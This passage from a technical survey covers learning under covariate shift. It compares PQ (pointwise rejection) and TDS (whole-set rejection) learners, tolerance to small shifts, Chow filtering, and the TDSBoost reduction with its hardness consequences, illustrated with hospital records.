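Neither method needs the bound on the sandwiching polynomials' coefficients that Goel and colleagues required. The known sandwiching polynomials for functions of several halfspaces under log-concave distributions lack such a bound, so no PQ learner for that class existed before.

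### New running times

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare their algorithms' running times with the best earlier ones for a constant error and rejection rate. A polynomial threshold function outputs the sign of a polynomial, so a halfspace is a polynomial threshold function of degree 1.

| Class | Training distribution | Earlier | With Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas with s terms | uniform bits | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |
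| Circuits of size s and depth t | uniform bits | d^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), formulas only | d^((log s)^O(t)) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | uniform bits | 2^O(d) | polynomial in d |
| Polynomial threshold functions of constant degree | Gaussian | 2^poly(d) | polynomial in d |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | log-concave, isotropic | none | polynomial in d |

For a DNF formula with d² terms, √s equals d, so the earlier bound is exponential in d. The new exponent is of order log² d. Ordinary PAC learning of DNF formulas under uniform inputs takes time d^O(log d) at constant accuracy, so handling an arbitrary Q now adds little more than one logarithmic factor to the exponent.

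For polynomial threshold functions, the bounds are polynomial in d but have enormous exponents. At degree 2 under a Gaussian, the sandwiching degree is Õ(1/(εη)⁸), which is about 10¹⁶ when ε and η are both 10%, even without the logarithmic factors. For DNF formulas and constant-depth circuits, the degree grows only with log(1/(εη)), so higher accuracy increases it much less.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials. They also note that some special classes have efficient TDS learners that nobody has yet extended to PQ learning, though such extensions have often succeeded once someone found a suitable filter.

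## Accepting test sets that have shifted a little

The original definition of TDS learning obliges the learner to accept only when Q equals P, so a moment-matching learner may refuse all of hospital B's records because of one typing error. Goel and colleagues therefore added a tolerance θ to the definition. Soundness stays as it was, with γ for the error permitted on an accepted test set. Completeness becomes stricter:

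if TV(P, Q) ≤ θ, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Setting θ = 0 gives the original definition. With θ = 0.1%, the learner must accept B's records even if one in a thousand contains a typing error.

Tolerance limits how accurate a learner can be. Suppose again that A's blood values lie between 0 and 5 and are all labeled "negative". Of B's values, 97% follow P and 3% lie between 6 and 10. The distance is 3%, so a learner with θ = 3% must accept. The new values may be all negative or all positive, and in one of these cases the classifier mislabels at least half of them, which is 1.5% of B's records. A tolerance of θ can therefore force an error of θ/2.

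Even with a looser moment test, a learner can reject a test set that has shifted only a little, because a few points far enough from the origin raise the fourth moment above any limit.

### Why the learner does not measure the distance

A learner that could verify that TV(P, Q) is small would need nothing else, because err_Q(h) is at most err_P(h) + TV(P, Q). Distribution testing means deciding from samples whether an unknown distribution equals a reference distribution or is far from it. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) notes that even testing whether strings of n bits are uniformly distributed takes about 2^(n/2) samples. As with estimating the ratio of Q to P, the samples may show no difference until some string occurs twice. For continuous inputs, no finite number of samples is enough in general.

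Tolerance makes testing even harder. A tester without tolerance can reject as soon as strings repeat too often, but a tolerant tester can't, because copies of a single string might make up 1% of the sample and cause many repeats even though the distance is only 1%. Goel and colleagues report that all existing tolerant testers for inputs with d real coordinates need time and samples exponential in d.

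A learner does not have to estimate the distance between P and Q, because it may accept a distant Q on which its classifier h does well, and it may reject any Q that is further than θ from P. Suppose the learner finds a set E of inputs that is rare under P, and h makes few errors on Q outside E. If the probability of E under Q exceeds its probability under P by more than θ, the distance exceeds θ and the learner may reject. Otherwise, E is rare under Q too, and h makes few errors in total. The number of samples needed to estimate the probability of E does not depend on d.

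The learner for halfspaces through the origin already works this way. In the earlier example with 100 measurements, the disagreement region has probability 1.6% under P, and the learner rejects if that region contains more than 3.75% of the test points. Any Q within a distance of 2.1% of P puts at most 3.7% of its probability in the region. Apart from sampling error, the learner therefore tolerates a shift of about 2%, although its definition does not require any tolerance.

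Bun and colleagues propose a general way to test with fewer samples. They replace total variation distance with "fooling distance", which counts only the events that some function in a fixed class can recognise. Testing it takes about d_VC/ε² samples, where d_VC is the VC dimension of that class. The discrepancy distance from domain adaptation is a fooling distance, because its events are the regions where two functions in C disagree. The discrepancy never exceeds the total variation distance, so a learner that accepts whenever the discrepancy is at most θ + ε has tolerance θ, up to sampling error. Its test error is at most about err_P(h) + λ + θ + ε. Tolerance therefore requires little additional data, but the discrepancy remains hard to compute.

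### From a pointwise learner to a tolerant one

A PQ learner supplies a suitable event for any class it can learn, namely "the selector rejects x". Goel and colleagues use it to build a tolerant TDS learner. Suppose the PQ learner guarantees an error of at most γ on accepted points of Q and a rejection rate of at most η on P. The whole-set learner then does the following:

1. Run the PQ learner to obtain a classifier h and a set S of accepted inputs.
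2. Draw fresh test points and compute the share r that lies outside S.
3. If r is above η + θ + ε/2, reject the test set. Otherwise, accept it and output h without the selector.

With 2·ln(2/δ)/ε² fresh points, r is within ε/2 of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 1%, that is about 106,000 points, and this number doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

For completeness, suppose that TV(P, Q) ≤ θ. By the earlier bound for PQ learners, the selector rejects at most a share η + TV(P, Q) ≤ η + θ of Q, so r is at most η + θ + ε/2 and the learner accepts. For soundness, suppose that the learner has accepted. The true share outside S is then at most η + θ + ε. Counting every point outside S as an error gives

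err_Q(h) ≤ Pr_Q[x is not in S] + err_Q(h, S) ≤ γ + η + θ + ε.

The PQ learner and the estimate can each fail with probability δ, so the total failure probability is at most 2δ.

Setting θ = 0 gives the original reduction by Klivans and colleagues, which shows that TDS learning is no harder than PQ learning. Tolerance adds only θ to the error bound. The reduction calls the PQ learner once and works whether P is fixed or arbitrary. For example, the PQ learner for halfspaces with noiseless labels under a Gaussian P yields a tolerant learner that also runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

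In 2026, Klivans and colleagues gave a reverse reduction for learners that must work for every P, which turns a TDS learner without tolerance into a PQ learner. Applying the two reductions in turn makes any such TDS learner tolerant, with polynomial overhead.

### Ten thousand test points

Suppose 9,700 of hospital B's 10,000 records follow P, and the other 300 come from a new population whose records never occur under P, so the distance is 3%. Let γ = η = ε = 1%, and ignore sampling error. In a second case, half of the records are new, so the distance is 50%.

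| Learner | 300 new records | 5,000 new records |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | rejects up to 400, errs on up to 100 | rejects up to 5,100, errs on up to 100 |
| Whole-set, θ = 0 | may reject all 10,000 | may reject all 10,000 |
| Whole-set, θ = 3% | answers all, errs on up to 600 | may reject all 10,000 |
| Whole-set, θ = 50% | answers all, errs on up to 5,300 | answers all, errs on up to 5,300 |

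In the first case, the pointwise learner may reject the 300 new records and another 100 that follow P. The tolerant learner with θ = 3% answers everything. It may make up to 600 errors, 100 on records the selector would accept and 500 on records the selector would reject. The last number is 500, not 400, because the learner still accepts the test set when the selector rejects up to η + θ + ε = 5% of Q.

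In the second case, the pointwise learner still answers at least 4,900 records and makes at most 100 errors. No value of the tolerance θ lets a whole-set learner do as well, so tolerance is useful only against small shifts. With θ = 3%, the learner may refuse the 5,000 records that resemble its training data along with the others. With θ = 50%, it must answer, but it is only guaranteed to make at most 5,300 errors, which is more than tossing a coin would make on average.

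A hospital that has a pointwise learner has little reason to discard the learner's selector, since it could send the 400 rejected records to a doctor. Whole-set acceptance makes sense when partial answers are useless or when no good pointwise learner exists, which can happen when labels are noisy.

### Filtering directly when labels are noisy

With noisy labels, even the best PQ learner may have an error or a rejection rate of order √λ, and the reduction passes this on to the whole-set learner. If λ is 1%, √λ is 10%. A TDS learner can achieve an error of order λ. Goel and colleagues therefore build a second tolerant learner directly from their spectral filter, which deletes test points at which low-degree polynomials take suspiciously large values:

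1. Run the filter with its caution parameter α set to 1.
2. Reject the test set if the filter's selector rejects more than slightly over 2θ of it.
3. Otherwise, fit a low-degree polynomial to the training labels by least squares, accept, and predict its sign.

Setting α = 1 would be useless for PQ learning. The selector's rejection rate under P is at most about α·TV(P, Q), so with α = 1 it could reject half of P when the distance is 50%. A PQ learner must use a small α to prevent this, which raises its error bound. The whole-set learner needs few rejections only when Q is within θ of P, because it may reject the whole test set when Q is further away. It can therefore keep α = 1, which makes the factor 200/α in the error bound only 200.

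The limit of 2θ follows from the same bound. If TV(P, Q) ≤ θ, the selector rejects at most about θ of P and hence at most about 2θ of Q, so the learner accepts. After acceptance, the points that the selector rejects contribute at most about 2θ to the error, and the others contribute a constant multiple of λ plus a small term. The total error is therefore at most

O(λ) + 2θ + ε.

The theorem requires L2 sandwiching polynomials whose average squared gap is of order ε, instead of ε·η as in PQ learning. For intersections of ℓ halfspaces under a Gaussian P, this lowers the running time from d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) to d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²), which matches what Klivans and colleagues obtained for TDS learning without tolerance. Adding tolerance does not increase their running times for single halfspaces with noisy labels or for decision trees either.

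The learner also accepts some test sets that are far from P. Goel and colleagues show that, with high probability, it accepts any Q whose density is at most twice that of P everywhere. In the earlier example where half of A's patients but all of B's are women, the total variation distance is 50%, yet the average square of a polynomial at most doubles. With α = 1, the filter continues only if some average square is about 50 times as large under Q as under P, so it stops immediately and rejects almost nothing. The learner therefore accepts this large but harmless shift even if θ, its tolerance in total variation distance, is 0.

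### A better trade-off from the Chow filter

In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues replaced the spectral filter with their Chow filter, so L1 sandwiching polynomials are enough for tolerant TDS learning. Their 2024 TDS learner also needed only L1 sandwiching, but it was not tolerant.

Their bound makes the price of tolerance explicit. Let f* be the function in C that achieves λ, and let a be the training error of f* plus the smallest training error of any function in C. For any filter parameter R above 1, the test error is at most

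err_Q(f*) + R·a + θ·R/(R − 1) + ε.

When the distance is at most θ, the filter rejects at most about θ/(R − 1) of P. Adding θ gives the third term, which bounds the share of Q the filter rejects. A large R reduces this share but multiplies the training errors.

Suppose that f* mislabels 1% of P and 1% of Q, that no function in C does better on P, and that θ is 3%. Then a is 2%, and the bound depends on R as follows:

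| R | Error on Q of f* | R·a | θ·R/(R − 1) | Total, without ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1% | 2.2% | 33% | 36.2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 11 | 1% | 22% | 3.3% | 26.3% |

The best value of R is 1 + √(θ/a), or about 2.2 here, which gives a bound of 10.9%. The learner cannot compute this R exactly, because the training error of f* depends on which function also does well on Q. Using a PQ learner as a black box gives the much weaker bound err_Q(f*) + a/η + η + θ + ε. The sum a/η + η is at least 2√a, or 28% in this example, so the total is at least 32% before adding ε.

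Chandrasekaran and colleagues also derive a version in which λ appears without a constant factor. By setting R close to 1, they bound the error by

λ + opt + 4√θ + ε,

where opt is the smallest training error in C. With θ = 0, this matches the usual guarantee for TDS learning with noisy labels. It is useful only for very small tolerances, since 4√θ is 4% for θ = 0.01% and 69% for θ = 3%.

The new learner needs an average gap of order ε, while the corresponding PQ learner needs one of order ε·η. For degree-2 polynomial threshold functions under a Gaussian P, this lowers the required polynomial degree from Õ(1/(εη)⁸) to Õ(1/ε⁸). If ε and η are both 10%, the degree falls from about 10¹⁶ to about 10⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is still far too high to be practical. Some TDS learners for special classes have no tolerant version yet.

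### Choosing θ

The hospital cannot measure the distance before it sets the tolerance θ, so it chooses θ based on how much error it can accept. If B can accept an error of at most 5% and γ = η = ε = 1%, the reduction from PQ learning allows θ = 2%. With a larger θ, the learner would have to accept test sets for which it can guarantee only a higher error.

B can also postpone the choice of θ, because the soundness proof bounds the error by γ plus the share of Q that the selector rejects, whatever θ is. If the selector rejects 2.4% of the fresh test points, the error is at most 1% + 2.4% + 0.5% = 3.9%, where the last term allows for the inaccuracy of the estimate. B can then decide whether 3.9% is acceptable. Fixing θ in advance is still useful because it guarantees that the learner will not refuse small shifts.

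Tolerance also makes a rejection more informative. If a learner with θ = 0 rejects, B can conclude only that Q probably differs from P, perhaps by one record in a million. If a learner with θ = 3% rejects, the distance is probably more than 3%. The selector gives a more precise figure. If it rejects 30% of the fresh test points and η is 1%, the distance is at least 28.5%, again allowing 0.5% for the estimate. The distance may be large even if the selector rejects few points, because Q may differ from P in ways that do not affect the predictions.

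### Who bears the errors

The soundness condition limits the average error over the whole test set. In the first case with 10,000 records, the 300 new records might belong to patients from a region that A never served. A tolerant learner could mislabel all 300, which would add only 3 percentage points to the total error. If the training data leave these patients' labels undetermined, some labelling makes the classifier wrong on at least half of them. The guarantee of at most 600 errors holds in either case, and B receives no sign that all the errors fall in one group.

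The pointwise learner makes at most 100 errors on the records it accepts, so at least 200 of the 300 patients get either a correct prediction or none. This bound doesn't protect a group of 100 or fewer patients, because the learner could accept and mislabel all of their records.

Goel and colleagues warn that refusing to predict may lead to unfair or biased results if the rejected distributions overlap strongly with minority groups. A clinic that serves mainly such a group might have its entire test set rejected, while a large hospital with a few patients from the same group gets predictions for everyone. Raising θ reduces refusals but replaces some of them with unflagged wrong predictions. A refusal is usually safer than an unreliable prediction if a doctor then examines the patient, but this is less clear if the patient gets no treatment.

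If B knows which groups might differ, it can run the whole-set learner on each group separately. The 300 new patients then form their own test set, and the learner can reject it without withholding the other 9,700 predictions. But small groups make this test imprecise. With 300 fresh points and δ = 1%, the estimate of the rejected share may be off by 9 percentage points.

A test for simple rules could also find groups that B did not think of. Bun and colleagues give the example of patients with a certain disease, described by n yes-or-no features. The test must tell whether the features are uniformly distributed or whether a small decision tree picks out an overrepresented subgroup. Such a test could describe the group that has become more common in B's records, although finding the right tree may take a long time. The test would not show whether the classifier is wrong on that group.

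### Closeness to other well-behaved distributions

Total variation distance from P is a crude measure of harm. For example, one of the TDS learners for halfspaces through the origin predicts accurately on a uniform distribution over a cube, even though that distribution is very far from a Gaussian P. Goel and colleagues therefore left open the problem of designing a learner that accepts whenever Q is close to any member of a wide class of well-behaved distributions, not only when it is close to P.

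Their result on densities up to twice that of P is a step in this direction, but it does not cover the cube. With 100 coordinates, a Gaussian point falls inside the cube with probability about 0.02%, so the density under Q must be at least 5,000 times that under P somewhere. The spectral filter would still accept the cube if it used polynomials of degree 2, because none of them has a larger average square on the cube than under P. However, the theorem does not guarantee this, and learning most classes accurately requires a higher degree.

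By 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had developed universal TDS learners, which accept large classes of test distributions. Their guarantee covers the distributions in such a class, but a tolerant learner must also accept a distribution that an adversary has changed slightly. For example, moving 0.1% of the points in the cube very far away produces a distribution that is no longer log-concave, though it is still close to a log-concave one.

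Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended tolerance to more classes of functions. The February 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues on sandwiching polynomials uses a 2025 result that L1 sandwiching is enough for tolerant testable learning. In that related model, training and test data come from the same distribution, and the learner may reject if its inputs do not follow a reference distribution such as a Gaussian. The May 2026 learner with the Chow filter brought the L1 sandwiching condition to TDS learning, but it still measures closeness only to P. Stavropoulos's November 2026 formulation sharpens the error bound for noisy labels and again requires acceptance only when P and Q are equal.

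## Turning a whole-set learner into a pointwise one

Any pointwise learner can be turned into a whole-set learner by refusing the test set when its selector rejects too many points. Klivans and colleagues proved this when they introduced TDS learning, and they called PQ learning the "not-easier problem". At COLT 2026, Klivans, Shyamal Patel and colleagues proved that a whole-set learner can also be turned into a pointwise one, provided the learners must work for every training distribution. In this distribution-free setting, the two models are equivalent up to polynomial factors.

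The theorem applies to any TDS learner for a class C, provided the learner has error at most ε on the test sets it accepts and fails with probability at most 1%. The algorithm TDSBoost uses this learner as a subroutine to PQ-learn C with error and rejection rate of order ε, and with any failure probability δ the user chooses. If the TDS learner draws up to m examples from each distribution, the number of calls to it and the number of additional examples are both polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

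The authors call the equivalence surprising. A TDS learner's rejection does not identify which test points caused it, so it seemed possible that whole-set rejection was much easier to compute than pointwise rejection. Until 2026, nobody had ruled out a polynomial-time TDS learner for halfspaces under arbitrary P. The proof gets more information from the learner by running it many times, on artificial test sets and on parts of the original problem.

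### From a test set to a single point

If the TDS learner nearly always accepts B's records, the PQ learner can output that learner's classifier with a selector that accepts everything. The difficult case is when the TDS learner rejects them with probability 2% or more. It rejects a test set from P with probability at most 1%, so its output helps to tell P and Q apart. But it needs m test points to do so, and a selector must accept or reject each point on its own.

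The hybrid argument, a standard technique in cryptography, closes this gap by exchanging the points of a test set one by one. Suppose that m is 4 and that the learner accepts with these probabilities:

| Test set | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 4 points from P | 99% |
| 1 from Q, then 3 from P | 97% |
| 2 from Q, then 2 from P | 60% |
| 3 from Q, then 1 from P | 30% |
| 4 points from Q | 5% |

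The probability of acceptance falls by 94 percentage points over four exchanges, so at least one exchange must lower it by 23.5 points or more. Here the second lowers it by 37. A test for a single record x therefore puts x in second place, after one record from Q and before two from P, and runs the learner on all four. The learner accepts with probability 97% if x comes from P and 60% if x comes from Q, so the test classifies x as coming from P if the learner accepts and from Q if it rejects.

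In general, the total fall is at least a small constant, so some step has a fall of order 1/m. TDSBoost first looks for a fixed training sample on which the learner treats P and Q differently enough. Because the step with the large enough fall isn't known in advance, it then tries every position, draws several random sets of companions for x, and checks each resulting test on fresh points from P and Q. With the constants in the proof, some test outputs "P" more often on P than on Q by at least 1/(1000m), which is one in a million for m = 1,000.

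The argument also limits how sensitive a TDS learner can be to shift. The definition allows it to reject any Q that differs from P, but it cannot detect changes that almost never appear in its sample. If one record in a million has changed and m is 1,000, the sample includes a changed record with probability at most 0.1%. A learner that accepts test sets from P with probability 99% then accepts test sets from Q with probability at least 98.9%.

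### Why ordinary boosting gets stuck

The obvious way to strengthen such a weak test is boosting, with "P or Q" as the label to predict. AdaBoost, a widely used boosting algorithm, would reweight the points after each test, producing new distributions P′ and Q′, and would then need a weak test for these.

If the TDS learner rejects Q′, the hybrid argument supplies that test. If it accepts, there is no test and boosting cannot continue. The learner then outputs a classifier with low error on Q′, but Q′ may be very different from Q. For example, if the new weights put 99% of Q′ on a difficult 1% of B's records, a classifier with 1% error on Q′ may be wrong on all the other records, which are 99% of Q.

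Earlier work combined hybrid arguments with ordinary boosting to build learners from algorithms that recognise random labels. Klivans and colleagues point out that this combination fails here because a TDS learner may output a classifier instead of distinguishing the two distributions.

No choice of weights could prevent this in general. Where P and Q coincide, no test can separate them, and a TDS learner must accept. But the PQ learner doesn't need a test there, because it can use the classifier. TDSBoost therefore splits the inputs into regions instead of reweighting them, so that each accepted classifier applies to exactly the points for which the learner produced it.

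### Routing points through a grid

TDSBoost adapts the method of *Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008). It builds a branching program, a network of nodes through which every point travels. The nodes form T levels, with one node on level 1, two on level 2 and so on. Each node has a test that sends a point right if the output is "P" and left if it is "Q". The next node depends only on the level and the number of right moves so far, so a point that goes left and then right reaches the same node as one that goes right and then left. Because paths merge, the program has only T(T + 1)/2 nodes. A tree without merging would have 2^(T − 1) nodes on its last level alone.

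Each node defines a smaller learning problem. Its training data are the points from P that reach the node, with their true labels, and its test data are the points from Q that reach it. The labels still come from the same f in C, so the TDS learner's guarantee applies. TDSBoost works from the top down and does the following at each node:

1. Estimate how likely a point from P and a point from Q are to reach the node. If P's probability is below a threshold of order ε/T², reject every point that arrives here. If Q's probability is below it, accept every point with an arbitrary prediction. In both cases, the node becomes a leaf, which means that points travel no further.
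2. Otherwise, run the TDS learner repeatedly on the points that reach the node. If it accepts in at least 95% of the runs, make the node a leaf, accept all points there, and let the classifiers from accepting runs vote on the label.
3. Otherwise, build a test with the hybrid argument and use it to send the points to the next level.

Points on the last level cannot move any further, so if the TDS learner does not accept there either, TDSBoost accepts those that have moved right at least about half of the time and rejects the others.

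The test in step 3 needs an adjustment. Suppose it outputs "P" on all points from P and on 99.9% of those from Q. Nearly every point would then move right, so the number of right moves would be little help in telling P from Q. Long and Servedio solve this by overriding the more frequent output at random until both outputs are equally common on an equal mixture of P and Q. In this example, TDSBoost would keep a "P" with probability 50.025% and change it to "Q" otherwise. Points from P then move right, and points from Q move left, each with probability 50.025%. The adjustment removes at most half of the test's advantage over a coin toss.

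### A new scanner

Suppose that 10% of B's records come from a scanner that A never used, and that the other 90%, the ordinary records, follow P. Suppose also that the TDS learner rejects whenever it receives records from this scanner, and that the hybrid argument then yields a test that identifies them perfectly. Records from this scanner always move left. The random override also sends some ordinary records left, but only ordinary records move right. P and Q agree on ordinary records, so the TDS learner must accept at each node on the right and supply a classifier.

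The leftmost node of each level is the only one that TDSBoost has to split further. These shares of the records reach it:

| Level | A's records | B's ordinary records | B's new-scanner records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 42.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 21.2% | 19.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 7.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.40% | 0.36% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.013% | 0.012% | 10% |

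(The shares of B's records are percentages of B's total.) At each level, about half or more of the remaining ordinary records go right and receive predictions. The new scanner's records remain until so few of A's records reach a node that step 1 rejects the whole node. The resulting selector rejects the new scanner's records and almost nothing else, although the TDS learner never identified which records were at fault.

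### Bounding rejections and errors

Every point ends in a leaf, and there are three types of leaf. The table shows what each type contributes, leaving aside the small chance that an estimate or a vote fails:

| Type of leaf | Selector | Rejected share of P | Errors as a share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q rarely arrives | rejects if P is rare, accepts if Q is rare | at most ε/2 | at most ε/2 |
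| Last level | accepts after enough right moves | at most ε | at most ε |
| TDS learner accepts | accepts | 0 | at most 4ε |
| Total | | at most 1.5ε | at most 5.5ε |

Rejections count only on P and errors only on Q, so rejecting in a region that P rarely reaches, or guessing in one that Q rarely reaches, does little harm. Even allowing for inaccurate estimates, each such leaf contributes at most ε/(T(T + 1)). There are at most T(T + 1)/2 such leaves, so together they contribute at most ε/2.

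For the last level, the proof treats the path of a point as a random walk. Suppose that each test is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on an equal mixture of the P and Q points at its node. After the adjustment, a point from P moves right with probability at least 1/2 + γ/2 at every node, whatever its earlier path, and a point from Q moves left with at least this probability. According to Long and Servedio, the chance that a point nevertheless ends up on the wrong side after T levels is at most

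exp(−γ²T/8).

This equals ε/2 when

T = 8·ln(2/ε)/γ².

If a point stops early in another type of leaf, the proof continues its walk with imaginary coin tosses that have the required bias. The bound then holds for all points together.

In leaves where the TDS learner accepts, the vote has error at most 4ε on the points from Q that arrive there. Each point from Q ends in only one leaf, so these leaves together contribute at most

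the sum over all such leaves of Pr_Q[x reaches the leaf] · 4ε ≤ 4ε.

AdaBoost offers no such sum, because its successive distributions are not separate parts of Q.

The selector resembles the earlier rule that rejects x when Q(x) is much larger than P(x), but TDSBoost never has to estimate the ratio Q(x)/P(x) for any individual input. In the earlier example, P and Q are uniform on two random halves of a huge domain. A sample of m points looks the same as it would if both distributions covered the whole domain, in which case the TDS learner must accept. The learner therefore accepts with almost the same probability when the halves are separate, and by soundness it must label Q's half correctly. TDSBoost needs to separate P from Q only where the TDS learner can detect a difference.

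### Millions of levels

The advantage γ is of order 1/m, so the depth T is of order m²·log(1/ε). A value of m = 1,000 is modest, since d_VC/ε is about 2,000 for halfspaces in 100 coordinates when ε is 5%. With these values of m and ε, and γ exactly 1/m, T is about 30 million levels and there are more than 400 trillion nodes. With the constants in the hybrid argument, the guaranteed γ is about 5 · 10⁻⁷, and T exceeds 10¹⁴.

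Even for 30 million levels, the other costs are just as extreme:

- **Sampling:** The threshold for a rarely visited node is about 4 · 10⁻¹⁷. To obtain one training example at a node just above it, TDSBoost has to draw more than 10¹⁶ examples from P and discard those that go elsewhere.
- **Building a test:** TDSBoost may have to try m positions with about m sets of companions each, and check every combination on about m² points. For a single node, that is of order m⁴ = 10¹² runs of the TDS learner.
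- **Prediction:** Each test on a record's path runs the TDS learner again, so a prediction for one patient can require 30 million runs.

The finished selector and classifier must therefore contain the code of the TDS learner. They are also randomised, so TDSBoost could accept a patient's record one day and reject the same record the next.

These figures are worst-case bounds. With the same threshold, the leftmost path in the scanner example would end on level 10, after nine tests, because a perfect test separates the two groups quickly. But TDSBoost has to fix T in advance for the weakest test that the hybrid argument might deliver. *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* describes this as a drawback of the original method and presents a variant that can make good use of tests that are better than guaranteed. Such a variant might reduce the depth in easy cases, but it would not change the guaranteed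 advantage of order 1/m.

All of these quantities are polynomial in m and 1/ε, which is enough for the theorem, but no hospital could run the algorithm in practice. The theorem matters mainly because it implies that hardness results for pointwise rejection also apply to whole-set rejection.

### The hardness that whole-set learners inherit

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* had already shown that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable learning, so distribution-free TDS learning is now equivalent to both. It is therefore easy for parities, but for conjunctions it is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas. A class that is hard to learn when rejecting single points remains hard when rejecting whole test sets, even though whole-set rejection gives less detailed answers.

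For DNF formulas, the difficulty arises even without the grid. In the earlier construction, P consists of the inputs that a ten-term formula labels negative, and Q of those it labels positive. As before, the true f could be any of the ten terms or a contradictory conjunction that is never true. At least one term covers a tenth of Q, so no classifier has an error below 5% under all these possibilities, and a learner with a smaller ε must nearly always reject. If the test set came from P instead, the learner would have to accept. It can therefore distinguish a set of m positive inputs from a set of m negative ones, and the hybrid argument turns this into a test for a single input. The same reasoning holds however the positive and negative inputs are reweighted, so the learner must still nearly always reject test sets from Q, and ordinary boosting turns the single-input test into an accurate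 classifier for the formula.

The assumptions under which DNF formulas are hard to learn therefore apply to whole-set learners too. One is the assumption about random k-SAT formulas. Another concerns local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random string, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) uses this second assumption to show that, for any fixed polynomial limit on the number of examples, some DNF formulas with a constant number of terms are hard to learn. For every constant c < 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm within that limit can guarantee an error below c.

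Agnostic learners also give an upper bound for conjunctions, because they can do everything that reliable learners can and so yield TDS learners. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) builds on recent agnostic learners for conjunctions that take time exponential in about the cube root of d. The best known algorithm for DNF formulas has a similar running time. A TDS learner for conjunctions with a substantially smaller exponent, such as the fourth root of d, would therefore also be a breakthrough for DNF formulas.

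For halfspaces, the corresponding barrier is PAC learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Whether even intersections of two are learnable in polynomial time under arbitrary P was still open in November 2026, according to *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026). Under suitable cryptographic assumptions, however, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of polynomially many halfspaces, which rules out a TDS learner for halfspaces that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. This result is less informative about a fixed accuracy such as 10%, which corresponds to a fixed number of halfspaces.

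The reduction still applies if the data are required to have a margin. At each node, TDSBoost runs the TDS learner only on the points from P and Q that reach that node, so if all inputs are at least a certain distance from the hyperplane, the inputs at each node are too. A TDS learner that works only for data with a margin is therefore enough to build a PQ learner for such data.

Bit strings labeled by a conjunction have such a margin. The AND of k variables is the halfspace in which the variables sum to at least k − 1/2, and every bit string is at least 1/(2√k) from the halfspace's boundary. For 100 variables, that distance is at least 0.05, while the strings have Euclidean length at most 10. The margin shrinks only polynomially as the number of variables grows, so a TDS learner that runs in polynomial time on halfspaces with such margins would also handle conjunctions, and through them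 DNF formulas.

Unless these long-standing problems are easy, an efficient TDS learner for halfspaces needs either assumptions about P or more information than labelled and unlabelled samples provide. The TDS learners of 2023 and 2024 assumed a Gaussian or another well-behaved P, and the theorem explains why they could not simply drop that assumption. The reduction does not apply to these learners, because even if P is Gaussian, the training points that reach a node no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, and a learner built for Gaussian data has no guarantee on them.

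## Fixed training distributions and label queries

TDSBoost divides P into pieces and runs the TDS learner on each piece. This can fail when the learner is built for Gaussian training data. Suppose that only records with a positive first measurement reach some node, and that P and Q agree on these records. That measurement has mean 0 and variance 1 under a standard Gaussian, but mean 0.8 and variance 0.36 at this node. A moment-matching learner compares the test records with the Gaussian it was built for, so it rejects them even though nothing has shifted. TDSBoost then searches for a test that separates P from Q, but none exists, so it can neither predict at the node nor split it.

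An obvious repair is to compare the test records with the training records at the same node, but the known degree bound for constant-depth circuits is too weak to show that this works. The learner would need sandwiching polynomials that are close to each other on the part of P that reaches that node. If their average gap under P is g, their gap on a part of probability p is at most g/p. But p can be as small as about ε/m⁴, where m is the number of examples the learner uses, and m grows like d^k for polynomials of degree k. The degree bound grows with log(1/g). Making g small enough for such parts adds a term of order k·log d to log(1/g), so the degree it gives is always above k.

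The reduction preserves any property that each input satisfies individually. Klivans and colleagues mention a margin and boundedness, so a TDS learner that works for every P inside a ball yields a PQ learner for every P inside that ball. Properties of the distribution as a whole, such as independent coordinates, can be lost. Log-concavity survives restriction to a convex piece, but TDSBoost's pieces can have any shape. For example, a Gaussian with its middle removed has two humps, so it is not log-concave.

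### What is known when P is fixed

Even when P is fixed, some classes take much longer to learn with rejection than without shift. A PQ learner for a fixed P still yields a TDS learner, so lower bounds for whole-set rejection also apply to pointwise rejection. One such bound concerns monotone functions, whose label never changes from positive to negative when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Under uniform bits and at constant accuracy, ordinary PAC learning of these functions takes time exponential in about √d. Klivans and colleagues proved in 2024 that every TDS learner for them needs time exponential in d, so every PQ learner does too. They proved a similar result for convex sets under a Gaussian.

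It is open whether a TDS learner for a fixed P always yields a PQ learner for the same P. In their equivalence paper, Klivans and colleagues gave constant-depth circuits under uniform bits as an example of a possible difference, since these had an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. Days later, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave an efficient PQ learner for them using Iterative Chow Filtering. It needs polynomials of degree (log s)^O(t)·log(1/(εη)) for circuits of size s and depth t. A TDS learner needs the same degree with ε in place of εη, so when η = ε, the logarithm for the PQ learner is only twice as large.

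The table compares the best running times from Klivans and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*. The error and, for PQ learning, the rejection rate are at most ε, apart from the terms that noisy labels add.

| Class | P | TDS learning | PQ learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin, realizable | Gaussian | polynomial in d/ε | polynomial in d/ε |
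| Halfspaces through the origin, noisy labels | Gaussian | polynomial in d/ε | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
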